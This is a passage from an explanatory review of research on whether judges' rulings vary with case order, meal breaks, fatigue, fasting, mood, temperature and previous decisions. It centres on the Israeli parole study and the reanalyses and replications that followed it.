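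They also objected to counting postponed cases as refusals. Postponements made up 48.4% of the unfavourable category, or about 31% of all the rulings in the study. Excluding them raises the overall success rate from 36% to 52%. A prisoner whom the board tells to come back next month has not been turned down, and popular retellings in which judges send nearly everyone back to their cells before lunch tend to leave out this distinction.

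### What the authors answered

Danziger and colleagues published their reply alongside the letter. They had added whether each prisoner had a lawyer, using their records, and rerun all their regressions. Case order and the meal break still predicted the rulings in every regression. Having a lawyer was always associated with a better chance of release, but in some models the association was not statistically significant.

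They agreed that the law treats postponements differently from refusals but argued that psychologically both keep things as they are, which was the tendency they wanted to study. They also ran the analysis without the postponed cases, this time with the lawyer variable, and got the same result.

They had less evidence on the grouping by prison, because they knew which prison the prisoners came from on only 5 of their 50 days. On all five, prisoners from the same prison appeared both before and after a break, which contradicts what the letter's interviewees had described. When they interviewed prison staff again, the staff confirmed that lawyers were served in order of arrival. The two teams had therefore heard different accounts of the queue from people in the same system, and five days of records are little evidence for deciding between them.

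A smaller disagreement was about lawyers with several clients on one day, who might be able to choose which client goes first. The authors found 39 instances of a lawyer with two clients and 4 of a lawyer with three, fewer than one a day, and reasonably concluded that this could not produce such large jumps after meals. They accepted that behaviour in prison affects parole but said it could not explain their results because it does not determine the order. But behaviour could confound the results without determining the order, for example if well-behaved prisoners are more likely to have a lawyer who arrives early.

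The reply's most important omission is a new estimate of how strongly order predicted rulings once lawyers were taken into account. It reports only that order remained a "robust" predictor. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, pointed this out and thought it unlikely that the effect had stayed the same size. With more than a thousand rulings, a drop of 60 percentage points could shrink to 20 and still be statistically significant, but the popular argument for replacing judges depends on the larger drop.

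Glöckner also notes that controlling for a factor does not fully remove its influence if the records measure it only roughly. In the invented queue, having a lawyer could be a rough measure of having a strong case. If everyone in sessions A and B has a lawyer and nobody in C and D does, a researcher who looks only at the prisoners with lawyers will still see the success rate fall from 100% at the first position to 50% at the third and zero at the fifth, although the judge is perfectly steady.

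The reply therefore dealt with the simplest version of the objection, that prisoners heard late fail only because they lack lawyers. It did not show that early and late cases were equally strong, and a regression on the same files could not have shown it. Randomizing the order of the hearings would have settled the matter, but the boards did not do that. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) collected new records from the same setting for *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* and found a similar but weaker pattern that the presence of a lawyer did not explain. By then the dispute also concerned the timing of the breaks, because Glöckner's simulations suggested that a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch could produce a similar curve even if the cases arrived in random order.

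## Whether scheduling could produce the parole pattern

Judges may not want to start a long case just before a break. Glöckner pointed out that this could make the rulings before a break look harsh even if the judges' standards never changed. Favourable rulings took longer on average (7.37 minutes, against 5.21 for refusals), so if judges hold long cases until after the break, most of the cases they hear just before it will be short ones, which more often end in refusal. Judges would only need to know roughly how long a case will take, not how it will end. The psychology blog Mind Hacks mentions the thickness of the file as one possible clue to a case's length.

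### A judge who watches the clock

Glöckner tested the idea by simulating a judge who never tires or makes a mistake. The simulation generated 10,000 cases in random order, of which 36% deserved a favourable ruling, the same share as in the real records. Each case had a random length, longer on average for the favourable ones, and each session lasted up to 60 minutes. If the next case would have run past that limit, the judge stopped and heard it first in the next session.

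With 15 minutes left, almost any case fits, so the judge still grants about 36% of requests. With 5 minutes left, only 12% of the favourable cases fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. For every 100 cases that might come next, this gives:

| | Cases that might come next | Share that fits into 5 minutes | Cases the judge starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 36 | 12% | 4.3 |
| Unfavourable | 64 | 46% | 29.4 |
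| Total | 100 | | 33.8 |

Only 4.3 (13%) of the 33.8 cases the judge starts are favourable. The 66 cases the judge does not start would have to wait until after the break.

The waiting cases raise the success rate at the start of the next session from 36% to about 44%. In 100 typical cases, the 36 favourable ones take about 265 minutes altogether and the 64 unfavourable ones about 333, so favourable cases fill 44% of the judge's working time. There is therefore about a 44% chance that time runs out during a favourable case, which then opens the next session. Glöckner's simulated sessions started with a success rate of about 45%. The real ones started at about 65%, which is too high for this mechanism to explain on its own.

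The low figure at the end of a session depends on how much cases vary in length. Glöckner's 12% and 46% come from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, but in the real records it was about 5 minutes for both kinds of ruling. With the recorded standard deviations, the same calculation shows that 32% of the favourable cases and 48% of the unfavourable ones fit into 5 minutes. The share of favourable rulings among the cases the judge starts is then 27% instead of 13%. With this much variation, many favourable cases are short, so a judge who avoids long cases still hears them.

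Glöckner says in a footnote that he chose the narrower spread because a wider bell curve would have given many cases a negative length. He also ran the simulation with a Weibull distribution, a lopsided curve that allows a few very long cases and no negative ones, and he reports similar results. With the settings he lists for it, the standard deviations are about 3.6 minutes for unfavourable rulings and 5.0 for favourable ones, much closer to the records. But 28% of the cases started with 5 minutes left would then be favourable, and this share would never fall below 25%, however little time remained. Any lower point late in that simulation must be due to the small number of sessions that lasted so long. With these more realistic settings, a judge with perfect foresight would produce a fall from about 44% to 25% at most, or roughly 20 percentage points, compared with about 60 in the published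 graph.

### A judge who cannot see what is coming

Even the 20-point figure is based on a judge who knows exactly how long each case will take, although the Israeli judges supposedly saw no details in advance. Glöckner thinks staff may have given them some hint, perhaps unintentionally. He also simulated a judge with no foresight, who stops after the first case that runs past the limit.

In this version the pattern disappeared. It came back when Glöckner added two features of the original study. He removed the last 5% of cases from each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done for their graph, and gave consecutive rulings a correlation of 0.10. The success rate then fell by about 15 percentage points. Favourable rulings take longer, so they are more likely to run past the limit and end the session. Removing the last cases therefore removes a disproportionate number of favourable rulings.

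This result qualifies another explanation, from Mind Hacks' account of the paper. Sessions with many refusals do get through more cases, so they contribute more of the rulings at, for example, the twelfth position, which many sessions never reach. But this does not lower the success rate at that position if the cases are independent of one another, because the twelfth case is then no more likely to be refused after eleven quick refusals than in any other session. The mixture of sessions matters only if rulings come in runs, so that many refusals early in a session make later ones more likely.

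Glöckner estimated that scheduling could account for a drop of 15 to 45 points, and he did not claim that it explained the whole graph. He found the high success rate at the start of the day especially hard to explain, because a board was unlikely to carry a case over to another day and another panel. He suggested that lawyers might be particularly likely to attend the first case of the day, since they could then avoid waiting. The lower half of his range is more believable than the upper half, given how much the real cases varied in length.

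### Whether hunger could have so large an effect

Glöckner also doubted the original explanation because the effect was so large. When the success rate falls from 65% to 5%, the odds of success fall from 1.86 to about 0.05, an odds ratio of 35. To compare this with other research, he converted it to Cohen's *d*, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Dividing the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by 1.81 gives *d* = 1.96.

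Laboratory studies of mental depletion have found no effect close to this size. Glöckner cites a 2013 analysis in which Carter and McCullough corrected for the tendency of journals to publish positive results and put the average *d* between −0.10 and 0.25. In 2016 Hagger and Chatzisarantis reported a joint replication by 23 laboratories with 2,142 participants, which found a *d* of 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. At the parole boards, a *d* of 0.25 would lower a 65% success rate to about 54%, and a *d* of 0.04 would lower it to 63%. Glöckner allows that real work may exhaust people more than a laboratory task does, but the difference would have to be enormous to explain the parole pattern.

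The psychologist Daniël Lakens takes this argument further in a blog post. A *d* of 2 is about as large as the height difference between 21-year-old men and women in the Netherlands, roughly 13 centimetres. If hunger affected people's minds that strongly, he argues, society would fall into "minor chaos every day at 11:45". People would have noticed the effect without a scientific paper, and schools would no longer teach, or hospitals schedule surgery, just before lunch. Lakens also searched a large review of social psychology for effects of this size. Most of those he found were close to truisms, such as the findings that personality traits are stable over time and that groups reject people who deviate from them.

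Lakens accepts that an implausible result may be true, but he considers this one impossible. He says readers should dismiss it unless the authors can show how a psychological mechanism could be so powerful.

That is a good reason to reject hunger as the explanation for the whole 60-point fall, but a weaker reason to dismiss the finding altogether. The recorded fall could be real and have several causes, possibly including a modest effect of fatigue. The figure of 1.96 also depends on the late end of the graph, where the data are sparse.

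Comparing *d* across settings is also difficult because the parole calculation measures the effect against how much cases differ in strength, whereas a laboratory study measures it against how much people differ on a test. If most prisoners were close to the line between release and refusal, a small change in the judge's standard would reverse many rulings and produce a large *d*, even if the judge were in nothing like the state Lakens imagines. Nobody has measured how close these prisoners were to the line, so this possibility weakens the claim that the effect is impossible but doesn't show that the effect is likely.

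### Runs of favourable rulings

Besides a gradual increase in strictness, the depletion account predicts that a judge's earlier rulings affect the next one. If granting parole takes more mental effort than refusing it, a judge who has granted several requests since the last break should be more depleted, and less willing to grant the next one, than a judge who has refused the same number. Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019) tested this prediction on the original 1,112 rulings in *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, using data from Jonathan Levav, one of the 2011 authors. Glöckner had been unable to get the data because the people who gave the original team access did not allow the team to share it.

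Their analysis also found the decline within sessions, so outsiders have confirmed that it is in the records. But the prediction about earlier grants failed. If granting parole were more exhausting than refusing it, the odds of a favourable ruling should drop more after a grant. In their main model, each further position in the queue lowered those odds by about 34%, while each earlier grant in the same session raised them by about 43%. The next prisoner's odds were therefore 34% lower after a refusal but only 6% lower after a grant, because the two effects nearly cancelled out.

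Daljord and colleagues were careful to consider one alternative explanation. Two judges might both become stricter during a session, one quickly and the other slowly, without either considering earlier rulings. The judge who changes slowly will build up more grants and be more likely to grant the next request. If a model assumes that both become stricter at the same rate, its estimates will wrongly suggest that one grant leads to another.

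Daljord and colleagues therefore estimated separate effects for each of the eight judges. The average effect of earlier grants shrank by about half but remained positive. For two judges it was clearly positive, which contradicts the theory. For three it was negative, as the theory requires, but the estimates were too imprecise to mean much, and one was practically zero. Six judges showed a decline within sessions and a recovery after breaks, and the other two showed no clear sign of either. Only one judge's rulings matched all three predictions. The judges averaged about 140 rulings each, so these individual results are noisy, and the researchers treat them as exploratory.

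Daljord and colleagues test one theory of depletion, and their test does not rule out ordinary tiredness. A tired judge might deliberate less and rely more on first impressions, which could make rulings harsher or more lenient depending on the case. The researchers say that testing this explanation properly may require data on the judges' mental states.

They also assumed that the order of cases was random. If similar cases tended to be heard together, for instance because they came from the same prison, favourable rulings would occur in runs even if no ruling influenced the next. The runs are therefore evidence against this form of depletion only if the order was random, and they could instead be a sign that it was not.

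### New records from the same setting

Meier and colleagues collected further records from 2005, 2006 and 2008. They started with 2,360 cases before nine judges and removed 779 postponed cases, 91 in which the lawyer and the prosecution had agreed on the outcome beforehand, and 454 that did not concern a new request for parole. They also dropped incomplete or inconsistent records and prisoners with sentences of more than eight years. This left 804 rulings from 82 days, and 58% of them were favourable.

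The success rate again fell during a session, by 1.38 percentage points with each position. The standard error was 0.32, so the plausible range is about 0.75 to 2.0 points. This estimate controls for the judge, the session, the day of the week, whether the prisoner had a lawyer and the main facts in the file. Without any of these controls, the fall was 2.13 points per position.

Meier and colleagues say in a footnote that the raw success rate fell from 60% to around 30%, but in the main text they say that a prisoner who appears early has an advantage of up to 20 points. Over 14 positions, a fall of 2.13 points per position adds up to 30 points and a fall of 1.38 adds up to 19, so the discrepancy is about as large as the difference the controls make. Few prisoners were exposed to the whole decline. The average position was about sixth, and moving from first to sixth lowers the success rate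 by about 7 points on the main estimate.

A decline from 60% to 30% corresponds to an odds ratio of 3.5, or a *d* of about 0.7. That is much larger than the laboratory effects but much smaller than the difference in height between men and women, so Lakens's argument that the effect is impossibly large is weaker here.

Meier and colleagues suggest that the decline they found may be smaller because they kept the last 5% of cases in each session, which the 2011 graph left out. Glöckner had found that leaving out those cases makes the curve steeper. But this can hardly be the whole reason, because Daljord and colleagues found a steep decline in the original data with all 1,112 rulings included.

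### Lawyers and the order of the queue

Meier and colleagues checked whether late cases were weaker by looking for changes in 12 measures during the session. Eleven stayed roughly level, including the number of previous imprisonments, the length of the sentence and behaviour in prison, which the 2011 regressions had lacked. The twelfth, the share of prisoners with a lawyer, fell by about 3 percentage points with each position, which fits Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's claim that unrepresented prisoners usually go last.

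Officials told the researchers that the prison service set the order of the queue at random, although traffic could delay the vans from the prisons and some of the lawyers. A random order would not put represented prisoners early so consistently, and late lawyers would, if anything, move their own clients later.

Lawyers still account for only part of the decline. Other things being equal, prisoners with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to get parole. If the share of prisoners with a lawyer falls by 3 points at each position, this advantage explains a fall in the success rate of about half a point per position, a quarter of the raw fall of 2.13 points. Meier and colleagues also analysed prisoners with and without lawyers separately, and the success rate fell during the session in both groups. When they weighted the cases so that early and late prisoners had lawyers equally often, the rate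 fell by 1.45 points per position. Adjusting for how many cases each lawyer handled, or for which prison the prisoner came from where the records gave it, made little difference.

The main results, in percentage points per position, are:

| Cases in the analysis | Fall per position | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All 804, no controls | 2.13 | 0.39 |
| All 804, with controls | 1.38 | 0.32 |
| Only prisoners with a lawyer | 1.65 | 0.53 |
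| Only prisoners without a lawyer | 1.25 | 0.44 |
| All 804, compared only within the same judge's session | 1.65 | 0.51 |
| Without the first three cases of each session | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Without the last three cases of each session | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Without the last five minutes of each session | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| With postponed cases added as refusals | 1.61 | 0.29 |

### Testing the clock-watching judge

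Sessions with many refusals get through more cases, so they are overrepresented at the later positions. Comparing cases within sessions avoids this problem, because each case is compared only with others that the same judge heard between the same two breaks. But a judge could still avoid taking long cases at the end of every session, so the comparison does not answer Glöckner's main point.

If judges do that, cases at the start of a session should be longer than those at the end. Meier and colleagues found no such trend. The length of a case changed by 0.04 minutes per position, with a standard error of 0.16. This is useful evidence against the scheduling explanation, but the margin of error is wide enough that cases could still become about 2.7 minutes shorter over ten positions, which is more than the average difference between favourable and unfavourable rulings in the 2011 data.

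Meier and colleagues also removed the cases that scheduling should affect most. In Glöckner's simulation, the judge's habit mainly changes the beginning and end of a session, so if scheduling explained the decline, it should nearly vanish without those cases. Instead it shrank by about a third, to between 0.90 and 0.97 points per position. Meier and colleagues emphasise that the estimates remain large, but the same result could mean that scheduling is responsible for a third of the effect. Both readings are uncertain because the samples are smaller, and the estimate without the first three cases is only borderline statistically significant.

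Another of their tests is not strong evidence against Glöckner's account. They argue that if he were right, the minutes since the last break should predict rulings less well than the number of cases does, and they found that the minutes predict rulings very well. Glöckner himself wrote that his account could not easily explain an effect of time. But in his simulation, long cases are kept out when too little time is left in the session, so rulings could still vary with time.

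Finally, Meier and colleagues looked for the runs of similar rulings that Glöckner's version without foresight needs. Adjusting for the share of favourable rulings earlier in the day reduced the decline per position from 1.38 to 1.03 but did not eliminate it. That share was a strong predictor. When it was 10 points higher, the next prisoner's chances were about 6 points higher. Some days were evidently more favourable than others, whether because of the judge or the cases.

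### How far to trust the new estimate

Leaving out postponed cases matters because postponements became more common as the session went on. Meier and colleagues say that the boards postponed these cases for administrative reasons. If so, the late cases may have been less well prepared, which would be another sign that the order was not random. Alternatively, tired judges may have put off decisions. Counting the postponed cases as refusals makes the decline slightly steeper, so leaving them out did not create it, but this doesn't show which explanation is correct.

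The effect was also larger for the 472 prisoners whose files had information on their behaviour in prison. Their success rate fell by 2.05 points per position, while the rate for the other 332 fell by 0.36, which is statistically indistinguishable from no decline. The statistical model accounted for 77% of the variation in rulings on the second group, so the judge's condition may have had little left to influence. A prisoner's place in the queue seems to matter mostly when the outcome is not clear from the file.

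Meier and colleagues had no transcripts of the hearings, where lawyers and prisoners may have raised circumstances missing from the files. To judge how much such gaps could matter, they used the economist Emily Oster's method, which compares the estimate before and after adding controls. They calculate that unrecorded differences between early and late prisoners would have to be more than three times as important as the recorded ones to explain the whole decline. This is reassuring only if the missing facts behave like the recorded ones. They also had to guess how much of the variation in rulings any set of facts could explain, and their guess works out to about 60%.

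The paper's main finding is that prisoners who appeared later in a session returned to prison more often. Meier and colleagues attribute this to the longer time those prisoners served, but the same pattern would appear if riskier prisoners came later in the session.

Two of the four authors, Levav and Liora Avnaim, also co-wrote the 2011 study, so the new paper is not an independent replication. Outsiders cannot try different exclusions or look more closely at the postponed cases, because a confidentiality agreement with the courts prevents the team from sharing the records. If one accepts the records as they are, appearing sixth instead of first lowers a prisoner's chance of a favorable ruling by about 5 to 7 percentage points, depending on whether the analysis includes the ends of the session. Lawyers and scheduling do not seem to explain all of that drop. Fatigue might explain the rest,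 but late cases may also have been weaker in ways nobody recorded.

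## Tests of fatigue, hunger and mood in other courts

If tiredness or hunger makes judges harsher, the effect should also appear outside the Israeli parole boards. *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue* (Shroff and Vamvourellis, 2022) tests for it at arraignments, the first court hearings after an arrest, in a large American city. It covers 96,318 decisions by 41 judges between 2010 and 2015. The judges released 58% of the defendants unconditionally. In most other cases they set bail, money the defendant must put up to stay free until the next hearing. Only about 7% of those defendants could pay at the arraignment, so most of them went to jail.

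### A large American bail court

The court's routine suits the question better than the Israeli boards' routine does. One judge normally sits for a whole shift, from 9 am to 5 pm or from 5 pm to 1 am, with one long meal break at a fixed time. The law requires an arraignment within 24 hours of arrest, so defendants appear roughly in order of arrest. Judges generally know nothing about a case until it begins, so they have little chance to save long cases for after the break, as Glöckner suspected the Israeli judges of doing.

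The raw release rate fell by almost 20 percentage points between 9 and 11 am, but most of that fall came from changes in the mix of cases. Shroff and Vamvourellis adjusted for the charge, the defendant's record and missed court dates, age, sex, race and housing, the type of lawyer, the courtroom and the judge. They combined two statistical models, one that predicts the time of the hearing from the facts of the case and one that predicts the decision. The estimate is sound if either model is right, provided the records include every fact that matters.

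After this adjustment, a defendant was about 6 percentage points less likely to be released at 1 pm than at 10 am. The release rate also fell by about 6 points between 6 pm and the dinner break at 9:15, but it stayed level in the sessions after lunch and after dinner.

Lunch made no visible difference to release rates, which were 0.5 points higher in the half hour after it than in the half hour before, with a plausible range from 2 points lower to 3 points higher. This comparison depends less on the statistical adjustment, because the cases just before and just after lunch were alike on the recorded facts. In the Israeli graph, by contrast, release rates recover fully after each meal. Dinner made no clear difference either, but lunch is the better test because some judges seem to have worked through dinner.

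Fatigue does not explain this pattern well. If tiredness caused the morning fall, 75 minutes of food and rest should have undone some of it or, if rest doesn't help, the decline should have continued in the afternoon. Neither happened, so some of the 6 points may reflect unrecorded differences between cases.

Shroff and Vamvourellis also tested whether tired judges take the easy option of agreeing with the prosecutor. In 39,157 cases with a recorded request, judges agreed with prosecutors about equally often throughout each session, and lunch again made no clear difference. Agreement is only a rough measure of taking the easy option, though, because judges released the defendant more than 40% of the time when prosecutors asked for bail.

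Even if fatigue caused the entire 6-point fall, from 58% to 52%, its effect would be ordinary in size. Glöckner's conversion gives a Cohen's *d* of about 0.13, which is within the range of the laboratory estimates he cited and far below the 1.96 he calculated for the Israeli graph.

The two researchers still think decision fatigue exists. They point to studies in which doctors ordered fewer cancer screenings and prescribed more unnecessary antibiotics as the day went on, and to voters who skip more contests lower down the ballot. They doubt that chance or poor controls could explain all these results, but they find the depletion theory unconvincing.

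Their own results come from one court system, and they had no measure of how tiring the decisions were. Their sample also leaves out cases that ended at the arraignment with a dismissal or a guilty plea. If fatigue mainly affects dismissals, they would have missed the effect.

### Traffic cases and New Jersey bail hearings

Hemrajani and Hobert (2024), in *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior*, examined dismissals in every traffic case that came to court in Pulaski County, Arkansas, in 2019 and 2020. Such studies are rare, partly because most American courts do not record the time of each hearing. At arraignments, judges were less likely to dismiss charges at the end of a session than at the beginning. Hemrajani and Hobert found no such pattern at trials and suggest that fatigue may matter only in some settings.

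That may be right, but a trial usually demands more of a judge than a traffic arraignment does, so fatigue should affect decisions at trial too. As in Israel, the order of cases could also explain the result, if the easiest dismissals tend to come first.

Torres and Williams (2022), in *Tired Judges?*, used observations of 284 bail hearings in two New Jersey jurisdictions. They measured fatigue by case order and session length. As fatigue increased, one judge engaged less with the hearings. Fatigue was also related to the bail amounts both judges set, but it did not seem to affect how often they departed from the prosecutor's recommendation, which agrees with the result from the larger bail court. With only two judges, one judge's personal habit can look like a general effect of fatigue.

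### Judges who became more lenient

Plonsky, Chen and colleagues (2023) found a change in the opposite direction in *Motivational Drivers for Serial Position Effects in High-Stakes Legal Decisions*. They analysed 386,109 decisions by American immigration judges on requests for asylum, which allows people who fear persecution at home to stay, and 20,796 jury decisions from eighteenth-century London. In both sets, decisions became more lenient as the sequence went on, and a break did not reset the pattern.

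Plonsky and colleagues attribute this to the wish to be, or look, consistent. A judge who has already granted several requests may worry that the next refusal will seem inconsistent. The judge then leans towards whichever side is more likely to appeal, which is the applicant if refused applicants appeal more often than the government does. More experienced decision-makers showed a stronger drift, as this account predicts.

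Stronger cases could also come later in the sequence, so the drift does not prove the motive. But it is hard to reconcile with a general rule that judges become harsher as they tire. Refusal may also not be the easy option in every court. An immigration judge who refuses asylum may have to defend the decision on appeal, whereas an Israeli board could leave a prisoner where he was and review the case later.

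Ramadan offers a more direct test of hunger, because observant Muslims neither eat nor drink between dawn and sunset during that month. In *Ramadan Fasting Increases Judicial Leniency in Judges from Pakistan and India*, Mehmood, Seror and Chen (2023) studied about half a million criminal cases before some 10,000 judges. The length of the daily fast changes from year to year, as Ramadan moves through the seasons, and also depends on latitude. On a single date, it can be up to two hours longer in one Indian district than in another. These differences let the researchers separate the effect of the fast's length from the effects of the season and of Ramadan itself. The courts assign cases to judges at random, and non-Muslim judges served as a comparison group.

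Each extra hour of fasting raised Muslim judges' acquittal rate by 4 percentage points in Pakistan and 7 in India. The length of the fast did not affect non-Muslim judges' decisions. In India, Muslim judges' acquittal rate was about 20 percentage points higher in Ramadan than in other months. If hunger makes judges harsher, some other effect of the fast outweighed it.

Judges may be more lenient during Ramadan for religious rather than physical reasons. *Judges fasting for Ramadan are more lenient* (2023), a news report on the study, mentions the idea of clemency in the ritual and compares it to the spirit of Christmas. In the report, Mehmood says the judges he spoke to in Pakistan all agreed that "we are too lenient" during Ramadan. They had noticed the effect without a scientific paper, as Lakens would expect if the effect were large.

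The study relies on the prescribed length of the fast rather than a record of who fasted, and for Pakistan it has only the month of each decision. Only about 5% of the Indian judges were Muslim. The estimated effect in India lasted for several months after Ramadan, when the judges were eating normally again. These month-by-month estimates were not statistically significant, but they make hunger an even less likely cause.

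Mehmood and colleagues also report that higher courts heard fewer appeals against decisions made on long fasting days. Among appealed cases, each extra hour of fasting lowered the share of reversals by about one percentage point. They take this as a sign that decision quality did not suffer. But convicted defendants have a stronger reason to appeal than acquitted ones, so a judge who acquits more people may face fewer appeals whether or not the acquittals are right. When the researchers tried to correct for which cases are appealed, the reduction in reversals grew to about two percentage points. They also found no increase in reoffending, which is better evidence that the additional acquittals did little harm.

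### Football and juvenile sentences

Mood is harder to study than hunger because court records do not show it. *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles* (Eren and Mocan, 2018) used the results of Louisiana State University (LSU) football games as a proxy for judges' mood. Bookmakers' predictions showed which games fans expected LSU to win. The paper compared the sentences that Louisiana judges gave to first-time offenders aged 10 to 17 after different results, using records from 1996 to 2012. A computer assigns these cases to judges at random.

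Louisiana judges gave juveniles longer sentences in the working week after LSU's football team lost a game it was expected to win. Sentences, including probation, averaged 513 days overall and rose by about 35 days after such a loss, according to ABA Journal's *Louisiana juveniles got longer sentences after unexpected LSU football losses, study finds*. The increase was 74 days among judges who had been LSU undergraduates. It was 46 days for black defendants and 8 days for white defendants. Unexpected wins had no significant effect, and neither did losses in games that bookmakers had expected to be close.

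An early version of the study covered about 8,200 sentences by 207 judges (Above the Law, *Football Is a Matter of Life and Limb in the South*, 2016). But a commentary by the Foundation for Economic Education notes that the period included only 14 unexpected losses. It estimates that each loss added 1,332 days in total, which at 35 extra days per sentence is about 38 young people. The headline estimate therefore depends on roughly 530 sentences from 14 weeks. Other events in Louisiana in a given week could have affected all of that week's sentences, so the evidence is closer to 14 independent observations than to 8,200.

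Eren and Mocan found that unexpected losses by other prominent college teams had no effect on Louisiana sentences, and neither did the LSU game played after the sentencing. These checks, along with the larger effect among judges who graduated from LSU, make coincidence less likely. But 14 weeks is still a small sample, and the separate figures for black and white defendants are based on even fewer sentences.

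### Temperature and asylum

Independent researchers have checked the claim about heat much more thoroughly. *Temperature and Decisions* (Heyes and Saberian, 2019) analysed about 207,000 American asylum cases from 2000 to 2004. It estimated that a 10°F (about 5.6°C) increase in the day's temperature lowered the chance of asylum by 1.1 percentage points, or 6.55% of the average grant rate, even though the judges worked in air-conditioned buildings.

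The legal scholar Holger Spamann rechecked the data and found several mistakes, which he set out in *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"* (2022). The immigration court in Arlington, Virginia, had been matched with the weather in Arlington, Texas. The daytime averages used Greenwich time instead of local time. All the cases from 2001 were missing because one pollution measure was missing for that year. More than a quarter of the supposed decisions were cases that applicants had withdrawn or abandoned, so no judge had decided them. After he corrected these errors, the estimate shrank to 0.4 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

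Spamann then extended the period to 1990–2019, which gave him 606,754 decisions in his preferred analysis. The estimate changed direction, and a day 10°F warmer was now associated with a grant rate 0.3 percentage points higher. His most cautious range runs from almost zero to 0.8 points, which rules out the original result. In more than 460,000 sentencing decisions by federal judges, he found that 10°F changed the chance of imprisonment by 0.1 points, again indistinguishable from zero, and made practically no difference to the length of prison terms.

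In their *Correction to "Temperature and Decisions"* (2022), Heyes and Saberian accepted several of the corrections but kept their conclusion. When they excluded applicants from China, about a quarter of the cases, the estimate returned to almost its original size. They argued that many of these applicants came under a special rule for people fleeing forced sterilisation or abortion, which had different criteria and relied on facts that were easier to prove.

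David Roodman, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, reviewed the exchange in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)* (2025) and sided with Spamann. If the special rule had left judges little discretion, they should have agreed about Chinese applicants, but their grant rates for this group ranged from zero to 90%. Roodman also checked Heyes and Saberian's result on parole in California. Their corrected estimate for 2012–2015 was that the grant rate fell by 3.6 percentage points for each 10°F rise in temperature. In the 2016–2019 records, the drop was 0.4 points, well within the margin of error.

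Roodman also describes how a false link between heat and refusals could arise. The original study used the date a case was formally completed, which came after the last hearing in 40% of the cases that judges decided. Spamann suggested to him that some judges dislike refusing people to their faces, so they write the refusal later, perhaps on a day when it is too hot to go out. The heat would then affect when judges write refusals but not whom they refuse. Neither claims that this happened often.

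The best-known evidence that heat affects court decisions has not held up, and Roodman concludes that selective reporting or publication is the only viable explanation for the original finding. The studies he lists from elsewhere are divided. One from New South Wales found essentially no effect of temperature on criminal cases, one from Texas found fewer dismissals and longer sentences on very hot days, and one from India found more convictions. Heat may still affect decisions in some courts.

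### Lost sleep and longer sentences

Most people lose some sleep when the clocks go forward in spring. *Sleepy Punishers Are Harsh Punishers* (Cho, Barnes and Guanara, 2017) compared the sentences that American federal judges gave on the following Monday with those given a week earlier and a week later. Sentences were about 5% longer on the Monday after the change. The researchers calculated that chance alone would produce so large a difference only 0.5% of the time, as Spamann notes in *Are Sleepy Punishers Really Harsh Punishers?* (2018).

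In a 2017 draft of that comment, Spamann objected that the finding used only one of at least two measures of harshness, and that another gave the opposite result. He also attributed its statistical significance to a transformation of the sentence lengths and to restrictions on the sample, and considered neither sound. With better methods, he found no significant effect in the same years, 1992 to 2003. That period contains only about a dozen sleepy Mondays, so a small effect would be hard to detect or rule out.

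### Reactions to the previous case

The previous case can also make a judge inconsistent. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a run of identical outcomes is due to end, for example that a coin is more likely to land tails after three heads. In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) examined whether asylum judges make this mistake. A judge who has just granted one application might expect the next to be weak before reading it.

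Immigration courts assign cases to judges at random, and each judge hears them in order of arrival. The researchers compared decisions that followed a grant of asylum with decisions that followed a refusal. They controlled for how often other judges in the same court had recently granted asylum, in case applications were getting stronger or weaker.

The size of the effect depends on which cases one includes. In slides on the study, Chen and colleagues give these estimates:

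| Decisions in the comparison | Number | Change in the chance of asylum after a grant |
|---|---|---|
| All consecutive decisions | 150,357 | −0.5 points |
| Without judges who nearly always grant or refuse | 80,733 | −1.1 points |
| Also on the same day | 36,389 | −1.6 points |
| Also of the same procedural type | 23,990 | −3.3 points |

The chance of a grant was 5.5 percentage points lower after two grants in a row than after two refusals. Narrowing the samples is reasonable, because the decisions of a judge who refuses nearly everyone can't vary much, and a judge is more likely to be thinking about a similar case from the same morning. But the effect across all consecutive decisions is only half a point. Chen and colleagues calculate from the largest main estimate, 3.3 points, that about 2% of decisions would have been different if the previous case had not influenced the judge.

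The researchers cannot say which asylum decisions were wrong, so they also studied two kinds of decision where the right answer is known. In an experiment with Indian loan officers, who received files in random order, the previous file changed up to 9% of decisions, but only among officers with moderate approval rates whose pay did not depend on accuracy. Baseball umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had just called one, even when comparing pitches that arrived in exactly the same place. These results make it less likely that the asylum pattern comes from the order of the cases.

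The baseball umpires' calls count against depletion as the explanation for alternating decisions, because calling a strike takes no more effort than calling a ball. A contrast effect is harder to exclude, because an average application may look weak next to a strong one even if the judge has no mistaken belief about runs. Under either explanation, asylum judges tended to alternate, while favourable rulings on the Israeli boards came in runs.

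### How much occasion noise these effects create

The main estimates in percentage points are:

| Study | Comparison | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Shroff and Vamvourellis | Release at 1 pm instead of 10 am | −6 |
| Shroff and Vamvourellis | Release just after lunch instead of just before | +0.5 |
| Mehmood and colleagues | Acquittal by Muslim judges in Pakistan, per extra hour of fasting | +4 |
| Mehmood and colleagues | Acquittal by Muslim judges in India, per extra hour of fasting | +7 |
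| Heyes and Saberian | Asylum on a day 10°F warmer, 2000–2004 | −1.1 |
| Spamann | The same, with errors corrected | −0.4 |
| Spamann | The same, 1990–2019 | +0.3 |
| Spamann | Imprisonment by federal judges on a day 10°F warmer | +0.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | Asylum after a grant instead of a refusal | −0.5 to −3.3 |

Apart from the Ramadan effect, none of these effects is close to the newest Israeli estimate of up to 20 points over a session, or to the original estimate of 60. A 6-point fall still means that at least 6 defendants in 100 would get a different decision at 1 pm than at 10 am. That matters a great deal to those defendants, but it is a much weaker reason to replace the judge than an effect as large as the Israeli estimates would be.

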